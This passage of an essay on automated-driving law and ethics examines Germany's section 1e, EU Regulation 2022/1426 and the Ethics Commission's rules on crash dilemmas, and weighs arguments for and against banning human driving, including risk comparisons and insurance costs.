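In 2021, Germany wrote part of this into section 1e of its Road Traffic Act, which covers driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. The wording comes from the federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). The EU adopted similar requirements in Annex II of Regulation 2022/1426.

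| Text | Top priority | Animals and property | Personal features | Number of victims | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2017 | human life, then avoiding any injury | both below people; highly developed animals above property | no distinctions | reducing injuries "may be justifiable"; no offsetting | Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving |
| Road Traffic Act, section 1e | human life | weight according to importance | no weighting between lives | no mention | Bundesregierung |
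| EU Regulation 2022/1426, Annex II | human life | no ranking | no weighting between lives | no mention | EUR-Lex |

The German Act is narrower than rule 7. If a car must either break a pedestrian's wrist or wreck an expensive parked car, rule 7 requires it to spare the pedestrian. Section 1e requires the system to take account of the importance of the different legal interests, but gives fixed priority only to human life. A court would probably still protect the pedestrian, because the bill's explanatory notes refer to the constitutional right to physical integrity as well as the right to life. But the legislature did not enact the firm priority for preventing injury over property damage that the government had promised in 2017. The notes cite rule 7 as the source of the clause but mention only its first half, on human life.

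The looser wording has the advantage of letting a system consider the consequences of hitting a tanker or a substation, which a strict order of people before property does not allow. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the clause might even let developers trade tolerable risk against mobility, but are unsure whether this is legally possible.

The EU regulation lists the priority of human life among its requirements for ordinary traffic, not among those for emergencies. Taken literally, this would make the priority absolute and forbid driving altogether. The requirement makes sense only when read with the regulation's general standard, which forbids unreasonable risk rather than all risk.

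The EU rules for emergencies forbid weighing lives by personal characteristics or putting the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside. The rules give passengers no matching guarantee. The car's strategy for avoiding or softening a crash should also take account of how vulnerable road users are. Giving a wheelchair user more room fits that instruction, but once lives are unavoidably at risk, the ban on weighing personal characteristics could prevent the car from taking the disability into account.

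The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the regulation in March 2026, did not change these provisions. It did include animals in a rule on automated valet parking, under which a parking function that must run without occupants may operate only if no person or animal is inside the car.

### Do numbers count?

Kriebitz and colleagues, one of whom sat on the commission, criticise the German Act for leaving the hardest questions open. The Act does not define "personal characteristics". They ask whether a car may hit a jaywalker rather than a pedestrian who is obeying the law, and they doubt that obeying the law is a characteristic comparable to age or ethnicity.

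Kriebitz and colleagues also want a clear statement on whether a car may consider how many people it would hit. They find it plausible that the Act follows the commission and the Constitutional Court in refusing to offset lives, but its text can support either view. A system must aim to reduce harm, which suggests that fewer victims are better, and the number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it. But the explanatory notes require any rule on dilemmas to respect human dignity, the basis of the Court's 2006 judgment. Kriebitz and colleagues argue that public authorities should decide, because companies lack the moral legitimacy. They considered the matter less urgent while driverless vehicles ran only in limited areas, but expected it to become more important with private use.

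The clause giving human life the highest priority was still in place in early 2025, when Nolte and colleagues quoted it. An Act of 12 May 2026 revised the ordinance on permits for autonomous vehicles, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). At a parliamentary hearing on the draft that February, the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA, 2026) supported bringing the definitions into line with international usage, though new definitions would not by themselves settle for manufacturers whether three lives outweigh one.

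## May the state make people use automated cars?

If automated cars become much safer than human drivers, a government could go beyond licensing the cars and ban human driving. In 2017 the commission treated this as a question for the future. It still is, because driverless services run only in limited areas and nobody could yet obey a general duty to use automated cars.

### What the commission objected to

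In the second sentence of rule 6, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving called a legal duty to use fully automated transport "ethically questionable" if it entails "submission to technological imperatives". It said the same of practical inescapability, where no law compels people but they have no realistic alternative. It added that nobody may degrade a person to "a mere network element".

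Rule 6 raises a conditional objection to a duty to use automated cars, not a ban. The German adjective, *bedenklich*, means "giving cause for concern". The commission used much firmer language elsewhere. Rule 9, for example, says that distinguishing between crash victims by age or sex is "strictly prohibited". The only prohibition in rule 6 is in the brackets, and it applies to degrading people. The objection would not apply to a duty that degraded nobody.

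The commission did not define a network element. The phrase resembles its summary of the Constitutional Court's judgment on hijacked planes, in which sacrificing passengers turns them into mere instruments. A more practical clue is Rule 13, in which the commission called central control of all vehicles questionable unless it safely rules out total surveillance of road users and manipulation of their vehicles. The commission feared that people could lose the freedom to travel unobserved.

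A law could require every car to drive itself but let passengers choose where and when to go, with no record of the trip leaving the car. Under a harsher law, a central computer could assign each journey a route and a time slot, store the details, and refuse the trip. Both laws compel people, but only the harsher one clearly makes them parts of a network. If losing the steering wheel were already degrading, every duty to use automated cars would be objectionable, and the commission would have had no reason to write "if".

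Rule 4 contains the underlying principle. In it, the commission described personal decisions as the expression of a society centred on the individual, and wanted the law to balance the greatest possible freedom of choice against the freedom and safety of others.

### Why safety alone is not enough

The commission first argued that autonomy includes the freedom to make objectively unreasonable decisions. A state that tried to prevent all such decisions for people's own good would not be treating them as mature citizens. The freedom to use a technology also includes the freedom not to use it. Compulsory automation would severely limit people's opportunities for personal development, in which the commission expressly included the enjoyment of driving. It concluded that a general gain in safety cannot by itself justify compulsion.

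"By itself" leaves open that a parliament might have further reasons, such as evidence that milder measures had failed to protect children. The commission wanted lawmakers to weigh safety against freedom democratically and with respect for fundamental rights. It wrote that no ethical rule always puts safety first, but it did not claim that freedom always comes first. *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020) supports leaving the matter to politics, arguing that the ethics of self-driving cars concerns decisions people make together, which neither individual moral theories nor social science can fully settle.

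The commission's examples, aggressive driving and exceeding the advisory speed limit (130 km/h on German motorways), are weaker than its principle because both can endanger other people. German law gives drivers some freedom to drive fast, but they must adapt their speed to the road, the traffic, the weather and their own skill. Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, note that the lack of a general speed limit does not protect a motorway driver from liability when excessive speed was a major factor in a crash.

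The argument also mainly concerns people who can already drive. Fossa (2022), in *Autonomy and Automation*, distinguishes autonomy as control over driving decisions from autonomy as the freedom to pursue a good life through mobility. Partial automation better preserves control because a person still shares the driving, while full automation better serves mobility because a blind person gains nothing from a car that might require them to take over. Fossa presents this as a puzzle for engineers, who cannot easily serve both kinds of autonomy in one car. It is easier for lawmakers, who can allow both kinds of car on the same roads.

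### Warnings, commands and emergency brakes

The commission accepted systems that warn tired or distracted drivers, because warnings prevent accidents and leave the decision with the driver. It was more critical of systems that issue binding commands. Its example was a car that will not start because the driver has not taken the required breaks on a long trip.

The commission compared this car with a care robot. A robot that lays out a patient's tablets is helpful, but one that forces the patient to swallow them takes away the patient's right to decide. It concluded that people must likewise remain free to get into their cars and drive while tired.

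This is the least convincing passage in the discussion. A patient who refuses medicine mostly harms themselves, but a driver who falls asleep can kill other people. The breaks in the example are also "required", so the car would be enforcing an existing duty. The commission seems to have been undecided. It first suggested that such commands might be for the legislature to weigh, but a paragraph later declared them incompatible with the idea of an autonomous human being.

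The passage is also hard to reconcile with the first sentence of rule 6, under which introducing automated collision prevention may be an ethical duty. The two are consistent if that duty concerns only what manufacturers offer, since a car with a required emergency brake still has a human driver. But a brake that acts against the driver's wishes is also a binding command, even if it lasts only a second. The commission did not explain how much of this intervention a driver has to accept.

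EU law requires manufacturers to install some automated safety systems but lets drivers override them. Under the General Safety Regulation of 2019, every new car registered in the EU since July 2024 must have automatic emergency braking, emergency lane-keeping and intelligent speed assistance, which alerts drivers who exceed the limit. Drivers can also switch all three off, but the systems come back on the next time the car starts. This approach is close to the commission's distinction between warnings and commands. By contrast, Fossa mentions a speed control that nobody could override, even in an emergency, as a possible problem for personal autonomy.

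### The government's promise

The federal government went further than the commission in its action plan of August 2017 and promised, "Niemand darf zur Nutzung automatisierter Fahrsysteme gezwungen werden" (nobody may be forced to use automated driving systems). The pledge is unconditional and is not limited to fully automated transport. But it does not mention practical inescapability, so a government could comply with its wording while human driving disappeared for other reasons.

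The pledge appears in the part on public acceptance and dialogue. The government promised binding legislation on unavoidable crashes but not on this pledge, and a later parliament could decide otherwise. The government's summary of the commission's views on autonomy, in the same document, mentions the freedom to use technology but leaves out the freedom not to use it.

Di Fabio, the commission's chairman, also stated the position more firmly than rule 6 does, without its "may be" and "if". CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* quotes a 2020 interview with Volkswagen in which he said that the state must promote new technologies that significantly reduce accident rates, but must not leave people no choice but to entrust themselves to automated systems. He said people should be able to decide whether to give up the wheel.

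It is uncertain whether the German constitution protects a right to drive. CleanTechnica suggests that such a right could follow partly from the freedom to move throughout the country, but warns that its writer is not a lawyer. Kranak (2020), in *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, tried to derive a right to drive from freedom of movement as a matter of moral philosophy, and failed. The difficulty is that a person in an automated car can still go anywhere the car can. The general freedom of action in Article 2(1) of the Basic Law is a better basis for the right. The Constitutional Court reads it broadly enough to cover riding horses in the woods, but the legislature may restrict it by any proportionate law.

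### The danger to other people

The commission makes a good case against forcing drivers to be safe for their own sake. But drivers also endanger pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, and a law that protects those people is not paternalistic. Elon Musk made this point crudely in 2015, when he predicted that human driving might be banned: "You can't have a person driving a two-ton death machine" (quoted in Responsible Intelligent Systems, *Should we expect a ban on human drivers?*, 2015).

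Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue in *When human beings are like drunk robots* that human driving should be illegal once driverless cars are safer for third parties. They reason that people may have a right to risk their own lives, but have a much weaker right to impose risks on others who have not consented. Society tolerates the dangers of driving because driving provides transport and convenience. Once driverless cars can provide both at a lower risk to others, the extra risk from a human driver is unnecessary. Sparrow and Howard also consider it unethical to sell driverless cars while the cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

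Suppose that human drivers injure 10 other people over some long distance and that automation cuts this by 80%, to 2. The assumed reduction is close to the one Waymo reports for all injury crashes. If automation reduces harm by a fraction *r*, a human driver's risk relative to the automated car is

1 / (1 − r) = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

Germany's general drink-driving limit is a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. In a large American study of drivers in Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale, crash risk at that level was about 1.4 times that of a sober driver, and it rose to nearly five times only at about 0.10%. By this measure, the difference in crash risk between an ordinary driver and an automated car would be roughly the same as between someone at twice the German limit and a sober person.

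The ratio makes the comparison look closer than it is. A drunk driver with five times the risk of ordinary drivers would injure 50 people over the same distance. Sobering up would prevent 40 of those injuries, whereas replacing an ordinary driver with an automated car would prevent 8. The ratio also depends on how safe automated cars are. If they cut harm by 99%, the same ordinary driver would have 100 times their risk without driving any worse. The 8 avoidable injuries are still a serious reason to ban human driving, but a weaker one than the reason to ban drunk driving.

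Drivers also differ in how much risk they pose. A careful driver who injures half as many people as the average would have only 2.5 times the automated car's risk. Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that a driverless car could be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. Banning human driving at that point would force many careful people into cars that were more dangerous for them. Sparrow and Howard expect engineers to close this gap quickly, and think that governments should in any case aim for the fewest deaths overall. That may be enough to justify allowing the cars, but compelling people to use them requires a stronger justification, and lawmakers should at least wait until the cars are safer than careful drivers.

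Müller and Gogoll also support a ban once automated cars are significantly safer, but it would cover only "regular traffic", and they propose a way to accommodate people who love driving. They note that countries balance safety and convenience differently but usually forbid behaviour they consider unnecessarily risky. Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, argue that under plausible conditions driving an ordinary car would become like driving drunk. They would then ban the production, sale and purchase of new ordinary cars, partly for the reasons given for compulsory vaccination. The comparison is awkward for the commission, which wrote that compulsory vaccination is in everyone's interest when it defended programming cars to reduce the number of victims.

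Much of this disagreement is about whether driving has value beyond getting somewhere. Sparrow and Howard count transport and convenience as the goods that justify the risk, and an automated car supplies both. The commission also counted the enjoyment of driving and making one's own decisions, which an automated car cannot supply. Existing law partly supports the commission's view, since people may drive to the seaside for fun even though the trip endangers others. But the law rarely lets people impose extra risk merely because they enjoy it, and it bans street racing, for example.

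Speed limiters are a harder case for supporters of a ban on human driving. They would save many lives, yet the public has not demanded that every car have one that drivers cannot override. Sparrow and Howard reply that a limiter takes something away from drivers, while automation frees them from a chore, so people will have less sympathy for those who refuse it. This is a plausible forecast of public opinion, but it does not explain why it would be right to ban human driving and wrong to require limiters, which restrict drivers far less.

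Dakota Digital Academy's *A duty to use autonomous vehicles* objects that showing a technology to be permissible is much easier than showing that people have a duty to use it, because a duty makes every alternative wrong. That is true, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want compulsion, but they may still be able to meet it. Kranak found grounds for a right to drive by considering consequences, including the harm that drivers do to others. A right with that basis depends on the figures and would become harder to defend as automated cars improved.

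Rule 4 suggests a compromise, because balancing freedom against safety means looking for milder measures first. Suppose that, in the example above, compulsory driver assistance cut the injuries human drivers cause from 10 to 5. A ban on human driving would then prevent 3 more injuries rather than 8, so it would be harder to justify. But assistance probably works best when drivers cannot switch it off, and the commission disliked binding commands of that kind. A state that wants to preserve human driving may have to accept more of them.

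Even supporters do not expect a sudden ban on human driving. Sparrow and Howard cite an average car age of 9.8 years in the EU and 11.4 in the United States, so human-driven cars would remain on the road long after better self-driving ones went on sale. They think lawmakers are more likely to ban manual controls in new cars, or to ban manual driving on public roads in cars that can drive themselves. The second rule would give keen drivers a reason to keep older, less safe cars.

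### Compulsion without a law

Human driving could also disappear without a ban. Volkswagen's interviewer asked Di Fabio whether insurers might make it too expensive. According to CleanTechnica, he thought this "certainly possible" and said that society would have to decide whether to accept it or to defend driving as a basic right. The commission had already warned in 2017 that "pay as you drive" insurance, priced by how someone drives, can restrict people even though it appears voluntary. Di Fabio had a similar concern about internet companies. The title of an interview with him, Di Fabio and Gelinsky (2018), *Paternalistisch sind schon die Internetkonzerne unterwegs*, means roughly that they are already behaving paternalistically.

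Insurance costs alone may not be enough to make people switch to automated cars. If claims cost €500 a year for a human driver and €100 for an automated car, human driving would be five times as expensive to insure, but the difference would be €400 a year, which many people would pay. The €500 would rise as other people switched only if the remaining drivers were worse than average or insurers had to spread fixed costs over fewer customers.

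A shortage of cars with steering wheels seems a bigger threat. Sparrow and Howard expect manufacturers to save money by leaving out the controls, and hire companies to prefer cars without them. Both they and the commission also feared that driving skills could fade. People who rarely drive get worse at it, and the added risk strengthens the case for stopping them from driving. The commission discussed this under the heading of irreversible subjugation to technology, because a society that has forgotten how to drive cannot easily return to manual driving.

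Courts could add to the pressure to use automated cars. Sparrow and Howard imagine an injured pedestrian suing a driver who took over from a safer automated system, and another victim suing a manufacturer for offering manual control. Thommen and Matjaz, in *Die Fahrlässigkeit im Zeitalter autonomer Fahrzeuge*, suggest that under Swiss criminal negligence law a driver's duties could include not carelessly overriding the system. People would still be free to take the wheel but would be responsible for doing so carelessly, which fits the commission's emphasis on personal responsibility better than a ban does.

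The commission objected to "the causation of practical inescapability" without saying who must not cause it. If the objection applies only to the state, insurers and manufacturers could still make automated cars practically inescapable. If it also requires the state to keep human driving affordable, somebody has to pay for that. In the insurance example, if there were as many human drivers as automated cars, a single price for everyone would be €300 a year. Each person who chose the safer car would then pay €200 a year towards the insurance of someone who preferred to drive.
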